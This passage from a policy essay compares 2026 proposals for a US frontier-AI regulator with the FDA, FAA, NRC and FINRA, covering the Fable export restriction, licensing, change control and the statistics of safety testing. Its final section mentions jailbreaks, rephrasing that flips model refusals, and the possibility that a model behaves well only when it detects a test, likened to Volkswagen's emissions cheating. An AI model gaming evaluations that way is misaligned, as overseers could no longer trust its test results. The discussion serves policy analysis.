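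| Congress | Hearings, budgets and new laws | The same powers, but no time to use them |
| Protection from dismissal | None | None |

The most important difference is in the right to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act on which the Plan B plaintiffs relied. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't challenge a decision just because the reasons for it were bad. OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because nobody had made an official decision.

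Delay would have been a problem even with a full right of appeal. Korman overturned Sebelius's decision after 16 months, and a frontier model may stay current for only 10 to 15 months. Commerce withdrew its letter after 18 days.

Congress was not much faster. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice procedure that the statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Under a statutory regime, these questions would have had to be answered in advance. The four members cannot compel a reply because they lack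 a committee's subpoena power.

The Cato Institute, which opposes an FDA for AI, concluded that the government had created "a licensing system in disguise" and that this was worse than open licensing because it was informal. Cato argued that the FDA's procedures, though slow, tie decisions to specific risks and let companies see and contest the reasons. In 2026, nobody outside the government knew why it had judged the models too dangerous to release or why it later judged them safe enough.

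Cato is right about the lack of standards, but it overstates the protection formal regimes offer when it says they guarantee due process. Plan B's supporters had a statute, a scientific record and a sympathetic judge, and they still waited 12 years. An open regime could also be worse for most developers. The restrictions lasted 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI, whereas a licence that took six months would delay every covered model, including those nobody is worried about. The informal system does less damage on average but gives officials more freedom to single out a company.

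There is some evidence that politics influenced the order against Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no restriction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months, publicly celebrated the order. The government's later request to OpenAI suggests a broader policy, but OpenAI also got a preview, while Anthropic got 90 minutes. Cato infers that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't show that, because Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing for weeks before the release.

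The dispute also ended differently from a licensing decision. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff for joint research and significant computing power. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, and the company presented them as voluntary. But an FDA reviewer cannot ask a drug company for laboratory time while its application is pending, because a statute lists the grounds for refusal and so makes such a request improper. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned of concessions like these when Trump signed the order.

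Regulators can act quickly and still give reasons, so urgency does not explain why the reasons are missing here. The FAA grounded the 787 within days of the battery fires, but its public directive described the defect and covered the whole American fleet. The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard, as happened in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin, but must then offer the manufacturer a prompt hearing. A law on AI could work the same way. Some evidence about hacking would have to stay secret, but judges can examine classified material in private, and the four House members had offered to meet behind closed doors.

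### Licences and free speech

Licensing drugs, aircraft and reactors raises few questions about freedom of speech, but language models produce text, which Americans use in essays, sermons and campaign leaflets. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. Opponents of licensing argue that requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint on the company that developed it and on everyone who wants to use it.

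An earlier lawsuit also involved export controls. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his own program. In 1999 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court held that source code can be speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, and that the scheme set no firm deadline and provided no effective court review. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. The decision is therefore not binding, but its three objections apply well to the Fable letter.

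The counterargument is that the government can regulate what code does even if code is speech. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but the order targeted its function rather than any idea it expressed. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network similarly concerns what the model can do. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's words were protected.

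This reply works well for a narrow licence that covers only dangerous abilities. It is weaker when officials withdraw an entire general-purpose model, since nearly everything people wrote with Fable had nothing to do with hacking. It fails if officials can refuse a model because they dislike its politics. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly, went promptly to court and carried the burden of proof. An AI licence with those safeguards would be more likely to survive a court challenge and harder to use against a company that had offended the president.

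Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never given an American company, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The label barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California found in August that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's continuing influence over its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in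 mid-November the ruling still stood.

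## The 2026 proposals for an AI regulator modelled on existing agencies

When officials restricted Fable and GPT-5.6, they improvised a form of licensing that no statute described. During 2026, company executives, legislators and scholars proposed more formal systems, most of them modelled on a named existing agency. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, so the best evidence of how they would work is the record of the agencies they copy.

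### Amodei's comparison with aviation

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but did not restrict what they could release. Amodei explains in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company feared stricter rules written too early would miss the most important risks. By 2026 he thought those risks were clear, and he proposed a regulator like the FAA. He compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly.

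Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test each model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. It could act only on those four grounds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

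Anthropic's companion page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would limit the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Amodei cites the FAA, but his plan would make testing compulsory and let the government veto a release, rather than require a certificate for each one. This is closer to the American drug law of 1938, which let a medicine go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, than to the 1962 law, which required approval. A veto spares companies a wait when officials have no concerns, but an agency with too few staff will let products through by default.

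In the same essay, Amodei asks for less caution from the FDA. He notes that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to produce so many good candidates that they will overload it. He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some trials. The two positions are compatible if, as he believes, AI's dangers are newer and faster-moving than those of the drugs it helps to invent. But he is conceding that a regulator built for slow-changing products obstructs those that change quickly, and frontier models change faster than most products.

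### The November outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. Much of this would apply before a company releases anything, so it is closer to the development licence that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023.

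The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company produced such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave it doing research with the older model for about half of each cycle. Evaluators could use the wait to look for problems that the new model might otherwise pass on to its successor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

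Embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees. Amodei cites bank supervisors as the precedent, and Anthropic has begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit evaluator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have influence only because the law puts them in the banks. He also argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that they will not be independent if the company's backers match the engineers' salaries. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

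Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary commitment. A statute like the one Amodei outlined in November would answer his first point, but it would not settle the question of pay. Boeing's authorised representatives had legal duties to the FAA but still depended on Boeing for their careers.

### Commissions on the nuclear model

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with five members and a chair. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. It would generally have to weigh the costs of its rules against their benefits, and companies could challenge the rules in court. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has also proposed a commission on the nuclear model.

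Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should issue licences and whether AI companies should fund it, so he borrows the NRC's structure more than its procedure for licensing reactors. That procedure would be too slow for AI, since NuScale's first certification took 71 months and an AI model may stay current for only 10 to 15 months.

The commission structure has lost much of its value, however. Fixed terms were supposed to help commissioners resist political pressure, but Sunstein accepts that, after the Supreme Court's recent decision, Congress probably cannot protect them from dismissal. He suggests that the president might publicly promise not to remove them without cause. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without giving a cause even though a statute required one, so an unenforceable promise would protect commissioners even less. Five members would still bring more points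 of view than a single administrator, and a member who disagreed could say so publicly.

Other plans would put the regulator openly under the president. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposes building up CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing centre. The centre's independence is already in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff, now part of a renamed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

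### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The brokers fund it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Review would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template, which Treasury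 Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

A private body of this kind could help with the shortage of experts that recurs among aviation and nuclear regulators. The FAA, for example, had 24 engineers to supervise about 1,500 Boeing representatives. A private body can pay more than the civil service, and most people who know how to test frontier models already work in the private sector.

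Industry funding is the obvious weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations piece compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but the public members' interests can shift over time. The piece recommends that only non-industry money pay for defining what counts as safe, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. Drug regulation already has a rough version of this division. Company fees pay the FDA's reviewers, and the industry negotiates over review deadlines, but Congress wrote the standard of proof.

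A private regulator also raises a constitutional question. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI body that kept a model off the market might need similar government review, which would be hard to fit into 30 days.

### Licensed private evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators instead of the models. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed it in July 2026 with support from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below:

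| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment |

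The evaluator would judge whether the company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding.

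These provisions would correct several faults of the Fable episode. An order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, then a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. Speed would still be a problem, because Fable was unavailable for 18 days, and a similar restriction could begin and end before a provisional order expired.

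The evaluators' incentives are a bigger concern, because the company would choose the firm that assesses it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also cites the credit-rating agencies and would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too, so payment alone does not explain why the rating agencies failed and the laboratory did not. Insurers supported the laboratory in its early years, and they wanted strict tests because they lost money when buildings burned. An AI evaluator might have no such backer. A drug company also pays for its review, but it cannot choose its FDA reviewer and owes the fee whatever the result. The Act could achieve something similar if officials assigned the evaluators, but it instead calls for an annual report from Congress's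 auditors on whether the evaluators remain independent.

Funding for supervising the evaluators is also uncertain. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan offered CAISI $100 million a year plus fees from licensing evaluators, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

There may not yet be enough competent evaluators. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that plans of this kind rely on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Aircraft makers know which rules they must meet before the main tests begin, whereas AI evaluators would have to help invent the tests while applying them.

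Safety groups want the government to do more of this work itself. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for binding government-written standards and compulsory independent audits. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for developers and a power to block models. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

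The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on auditing, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The history of drug regulation supports keeping a second authority. When the FDA approved aducanumab on weak evidence, European regulators and Medicare limited the damage by reaching their own conclusions.

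### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned congressional paper from November 2026, draws on the rules for nuclear facilities, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Standards officials, national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their facilities and models, but would have no say over content moderation or business decisions. Military AI would need separate safety tests.

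The examiners are the most convincing part. Like the NRC's resident inspectors, they would be government employees, so they would not have a client to please. The NRC also normally moves its inspectors within seven years to keep them from growing too close to the operator. An examiner with full access inside Boeing might have learned of the MCAS simulator test that Boeing's representatives did not report.

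The hazard scale is harder to copy. The Energy Department assigns a nuclear facility to a category largely by the amount of radioactive material it holds, which staff can measure, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a model would help someone build a weapon. The paper describes inspection in more detail than enforcement. It does not say who could stop a release or how a company could appeal.

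The main plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Who pays for testing | Who tests | Who decides | Appeal or other safeguard | Past failure avoided or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers | Authorised outside evaluators or an agency | Government, by veto | Protections against favouritism | Avoids Boeing's reliance on its own staff, but evaluators may still depend on the company |
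| Sunstein | Perhaps AI companies | Companies report and the commission investigates | Five commissioners | Courts | Avoids secret standards, but the president could dismiss members, as at the NRC |
| FINRA-style body | The industry | The body's staff | The body, under federal supervision | Undecided | Avoids the FAA's staff shortage, but increases the dependence on industry money seen at the FDA |
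| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers | Licensed private firms | Secretary of Commerce | Fast hearing, then courts | Avoids unexplained orders, but companies choose their assessors |
| Congressional paper | Not stated | Federal examiners | Not stated | Not stated | Avoids the FAA's lack of information, but sets safeguards before good tests exist |

### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, who had defended the restrictions on Fable, opposes any permanent AI regulator. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for slow service. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and said the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He also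 accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

The length of a queue depends on staffing and on the kind of permission required. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year and each takes one team of testers a month to test. One team can finish 12, so the backlog grows by eight models a year. Two teams can finish 24 and will usually keep up. The FDA's review times fell sharply after 1992, when fees began to pay for more reviewers. Sacks's warning therefore applies most to the FINRA-style body once its review becomes compulsory, and least to the FRONTIER Act, under which a release goes ahead unless the Secretary intervenes.

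The point about China is weaker than it sounds, because Chinese companies have kept advancing under a form of prior approval. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they are not evidence that China would accept tests for catastrophic risk.

Neil Chilson, who co-wrote R Street's 2023 article, was responding to a different official, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council. Hassett had said that the administration might release advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like an FDA drug, but the White House soon softened his remark. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Chilson argues that big firms can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, whereas start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. He would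 rely on voluntary testing, shared information and a quick response to specific threats. He also insists that any safety test should count the benefits people lose by waiting.

Two of the plans partly meet that last demand. Sunstein would generally require the commission to weigh costs and benefits, and the FRONTIER Act directs evaluators to compare a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk. But the comparison would depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $1 billion, which the benefits of a popular model could easily outweigh, but a 1-in-10 chance is an expected loss of $100 billion.

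### Exemptions for small companies

Sacks made the "DMV" remark in response to an August post by Amodei, who was answering criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and he pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training, and for less capable models. Anthropic's proposals do include such exemptions. Its 2025 transparency proposal excluded start-ups, and its 2026 thresholds would exempt a company that had spent $300 million on AI research and had little revenue, even if its model exceeded the computing limit.

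The exemptions help a start-up less once it succeeds. Suppose outside testing and the related security work cost $50 million a year. That would be 10% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, but less than 0.1% for one on course for $65 billion, as Anthropic was in August. A growing company might sell itself to a larger one before it reaches the threshold, as small drug firms often do before their final trials. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by adding duties in stages. At its highest threshold, $5 billion in revenue, the same $50 million would be 1%.

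Jeremy Kahn defends regulation by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. A kitchen inspection costs far less than a frontier safety programme, so the comparison is little help in estimating the burden on AI developers. It does illustrate the difference between a safety rule and a limit on numbers. None of the main proposals would let officials refuse a model because the market already has enough of them, as the Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse an airline.

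Some of the politics does resemble the Board's origins in airline lobbying. Anthropic has published a legislative proposal and promised it substantial financial backing, which is evidence that an incumbent is seeking the rule. Carpenter and Moss's test of capture requires this, but it also requires the rule to move policy away from the public interest. Sacks has not shown that outside safety testing would do so.

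Exempting small companies also reduces safety. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue. The FAA held small commuter airlines to looser rules than large ones, and they became much safer after it tightened those rules in 1978. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

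## Approving a product for one use and approving a general-purpose AI model

Most of the 2026 plans copy an agency's structure or powers. The approval decision is harder to copy because the FDA judges a product for one stated use, and a frontier model has no single use.

### What a drug approval covers

Each FDA approval names an indication, the disease and patient group for which the company has shown that its drug is safe and effective. Bodie (2021) explains in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* that the agency also reviews the dose, label, packaging and manufacturing plan, and that a company usually needs permission to change any of them. According to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks for that use, so hair loss may be acceptable in a drug that shrinks tumours but not in one that relieves headaches.

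A doctor may generally prescribe an approved drug "off label", meaning for another disease, at another dose or in another form, because US states regulate medical practice. Gabapentin is labelled for epilepsy and the nerve pain that can follow shingles, but doctors also prescribe it for hot flushes and bipolar disorder. The manufacturer has far less freedom to promote such uses. In 2018 AstraZeneca settled a case in which Texas accused it of promoting Seroquel, an antipsychotic labelled for adults, for use in children.

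Estimates of the off-label share of prescriptions from doctors' offices range from 12% to 38%. A 2006 study that Bodie cites put it at 21% and found strong scientific support for only 27% of the off-label prescriptions. The FDA has therefore never tested many of the uses for which doctors prescribe approved drugs. This is tolerable largely because the doctor choosing an untested use has medical training, can examine the patient and could lose their licence.

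### Looking for a model's indication

A frontier model has only rough equivalents for the parts of a drug approval:

| Drug approval | Closest equivalent for a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | The model's weights | Developers also change the instructions, tools and safeguards around the weights |
| Dose | The computing time and tools available for a task | Both can vary from one request to the next |
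| Indication | A stated purpose, such as writing code | People use the same model for countless other purposes |
| Prescribing doctor | The business or person using the model | Most users need no training or licence |

*Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that European medical law usually classifies a tool by the purpose its maker intended, so a general tool such as ChatGPT does not become a medical device just because people use it for medicine. Yet *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly relies on general-purpose models for health decisions, even though the models come with warnings against clinical use. A regulator that approved models one purpose at a time would either miss most of their uses or face thousands of applications for each model.

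Anthropic's proposal to test models for four catastrophic risks would not require a regulator to list each model's uses. The regulator would ask, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of its other uses. Drug regulators already do something similar when they check for liver damage from drugs that treat many different diseases.

This makes the task manageable, but the approval would mean much less. A hospital could not use it to judge whether the model gives good medical advice, so other laws would have to deal with ordinary harms. Regulators would also find it harder to decide how much risk to accept. The FDA can tolerate severe side effects in a cancer drug because the trials that reveal them also measure the drug's benefit to the same patients. No trial measures the combined benefits of all a model's uses.

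### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. Frontier AI met some of them better than others in 2026:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A registered molecule | Partly met, since developers name their models but others can alter them |
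| Identifiable firm | The company that submits the application | Met for the leading developers, but not for everyone who adapts an open model |
| Measurable risks | Mostly known injuries, counted in large samples | Poorly met for catastrophic risks |
| Observable testing | Regulators see trial plans and results | Poorly met, since outsiders see mainly what developers show them |
| Enforceability | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers make secret sales difficult | Partly met, since training needs large data centres but copying does not |

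Lack of data is only part of why AI risk is hard to measure. Doctors know how to detect liver damage and what usually follows. Experts can describe some AI risks but cannot give them a probability, and there may be other risks that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Even a known result can be hard to interpret. In the dispute over Fable, officials saw a jailbreak as a cyber weapon, while Anthropic saw it as something eight other models could do.

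Testing is easier to observe in medicine because many people and organizations outside the company take part, including hospitals, statisticians and funding agencies. Even so, the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish studies once a drug is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later. An AI regulator that relied on promises of later testing could face similar delays.

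Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can watch them more closely. They say this conjecture is unproven. If they are right, the present concentration of frontier AI would make licensing easier, but the regulator would also have a reason to accept that concentration. If training becomes cheaper and dozens of organisations can build dangerous models, competition would improve but supervision would become harder.

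The power to delay new products carries over well from drug regulation to AI. AI developers, like drug companies, depend on a stream of new products, so a regulator with this power would have real influence over how a company behaved between releases.

Regulation created some of these conditions for drugs, so their absence in AI is a weaker objection than it first appears. Companies must register an experimental drug before testing it on people, which is partly why the FDA can see the trials. The law could require AI developers to register their tests too. It could not as easily supply an equivalent of the decades of medical research from which drug regulators learned which injuries to look for.

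### Approving changes in advance

A tablet sold in December normally contains the same molecule as one sold in January, but an AI model may change several times in between. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can add abilities or weaken safeguards. A developer can also connect the model to a web browser or a laboratory's ordering system without changing its weights. Regulators must decide when such changes require new approval. The changes also make evidence harder to combine, because if an altered version causes an accident, the regulator must work out whether the evidence from that accident applies to the original.

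The FDA has faced a smaller version of this problem with medical devices that use AI, such as programs that read scans. In 2022, Congress allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the company lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their effects. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

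Suppose a company's program finds 90% of the lung tumours in a set of test scans. Its plan might let the company retrain it every three months on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version still finds at least 90% and raises no more false alarms than before. If a version finds only 88% and the company cannot fix the problem, it must record the failure and keep the old version in use. If the company wants the program to detect broken ribs as well, it will probably need a new application.

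The plans are deliberately narrow. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of changes, and that a company that departs from its plan without permission risks having its device seized. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, limits the plans to changes within the original intended use and says a company will usually need new approval to revise the plan itself. Joint principles from American, British and Canadian regulators, in the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, also call for a way to stop or reverse a change that fails to meet requirements.

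Most manufacturers have not used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for only 28 of the 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. A likely limitation, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, is that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee when it applies, and developers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them.

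A similar plan could work for routine updates to a frontier model. A developer might be free to correct errors or strengthen safeguards as long as the model's scores on hacking and biology tests stayed below agreed limits. The plan would be much less useful for a new generation of models, because developers train those to gain abilities that the old ones lacked, and they cannot specify them all beforehand.

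*Silent Updates* (2026) proposes rules for how to handle different kinds of changes to a model. A large gain in ability, a marked change in what the model refuses to do, or a new dangerous capability would trigger a full new evaluation. A gradual drift in behaviour would require the developer to update its documentation. A change to the surrounding system, such as its instructions, safeguards or tools, would require a report within a fixed period. The numerical thresholds are only illustrations. The rule for changes to the surrounding system may be too lenient, because giving a model access to a laboratory's ordering system could matter more than a modest rise in its test scores.

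### Review times and release dates

Frontier developers now replace their models faster than most licensing agencies can review a product. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced its successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and had a later generation by November, when it published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

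| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| FDA approval of a new drug, median for 2017–22 | 8 months |
| NRC construction permit for TerraPower's reactor | 22 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX, from the decision to build it to FAA certification | About 67 months, including design work |
| NRC certification of NuScale's first reactor | 71 months |
| From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 5 months |
| From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 | Less than 5 months |

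The FDA's eight months also exclude the trials, which take years. A long review delays each release but does not necessarily make releases less frequent. If Fable 5 had needed eight months of review from 9 June, it would have reached the public in February 2027. Fable 5.2, with its review starting on 9 November, would have followed in July. The public would still get a new model every five months, provided the regulator had enough staff to review two at once.

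During a review before release, the developer could still use the better model itself. A long review would therefore widen the gap between the public and the company's own staff, which was Howard's objection in 2023. It would also lengthen the period in which the most capable model operated outside public view.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older industries, because many AI releases are improvements to an existing model. Boeing does not apply for a new certificate when it changes a seat. A regulator could work much faster by examining only the changes, if it could reliably tell that the rest of the model still behaved as before.

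### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 3,000 patients and none suffers liver failure. The drug might still cause it in one patient in 10,000, and the trial might have missed it by chance. Statisticians therefore calculate the highest rate of liver failure reasonably consistent with seeing no cases.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Setting this chance at 5% gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

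*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is one in 1,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

| Trials with no failures | Failure rates excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 816 patients | Above 1 in 272 |
| 3,000 patients | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 test requests to an AI model | Above about 1 in 33,000 |
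| 3 billion flight hours | Above 1 in 1 billion |

The first row uses the typical number of patients Darrow and colleagues found in studies of drugs approved in 2015–17, on the assumption that every patient took the drug. Rare side effects therefore often become known only after approval, when many more people take it.

Aircraft makers cannot show by testing that a system fails no more than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 4,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for 250 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, which lets them estimate probabilities this low. The result depends on their assumptions, as MCAS showed.

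Nobody can yet analyse a frontier model this way, because its weights do not divide into parts with separate functions and known failure rates. Levy and Perl explain that proving how a neural network will behave becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. They recommend a statistical method that makes many small random changes to an input and estimates how often the network then gives a wrong answer. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, the method came within 1% of the exact figure in under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

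That result is encouraging for a small network with a narrow job, but the method measures random errors and does not cover deliberate attacks. An attacker keeps trying requests to find the rare one that works. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Levy and Perl also cite evidence that small changes in phrasing or format make leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A test of 100,000 requests is therefore informative only if the requests resemble those that real users and attackers will send.

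The 3/*n* rule fails altogether if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A pill can't detect that it is in a trial, but software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Repeating the same kind of laboratory test would never have exposed the fraud. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the deception, but an AI model might learn to behave well only in tests without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Ezell note that training could encourage this.

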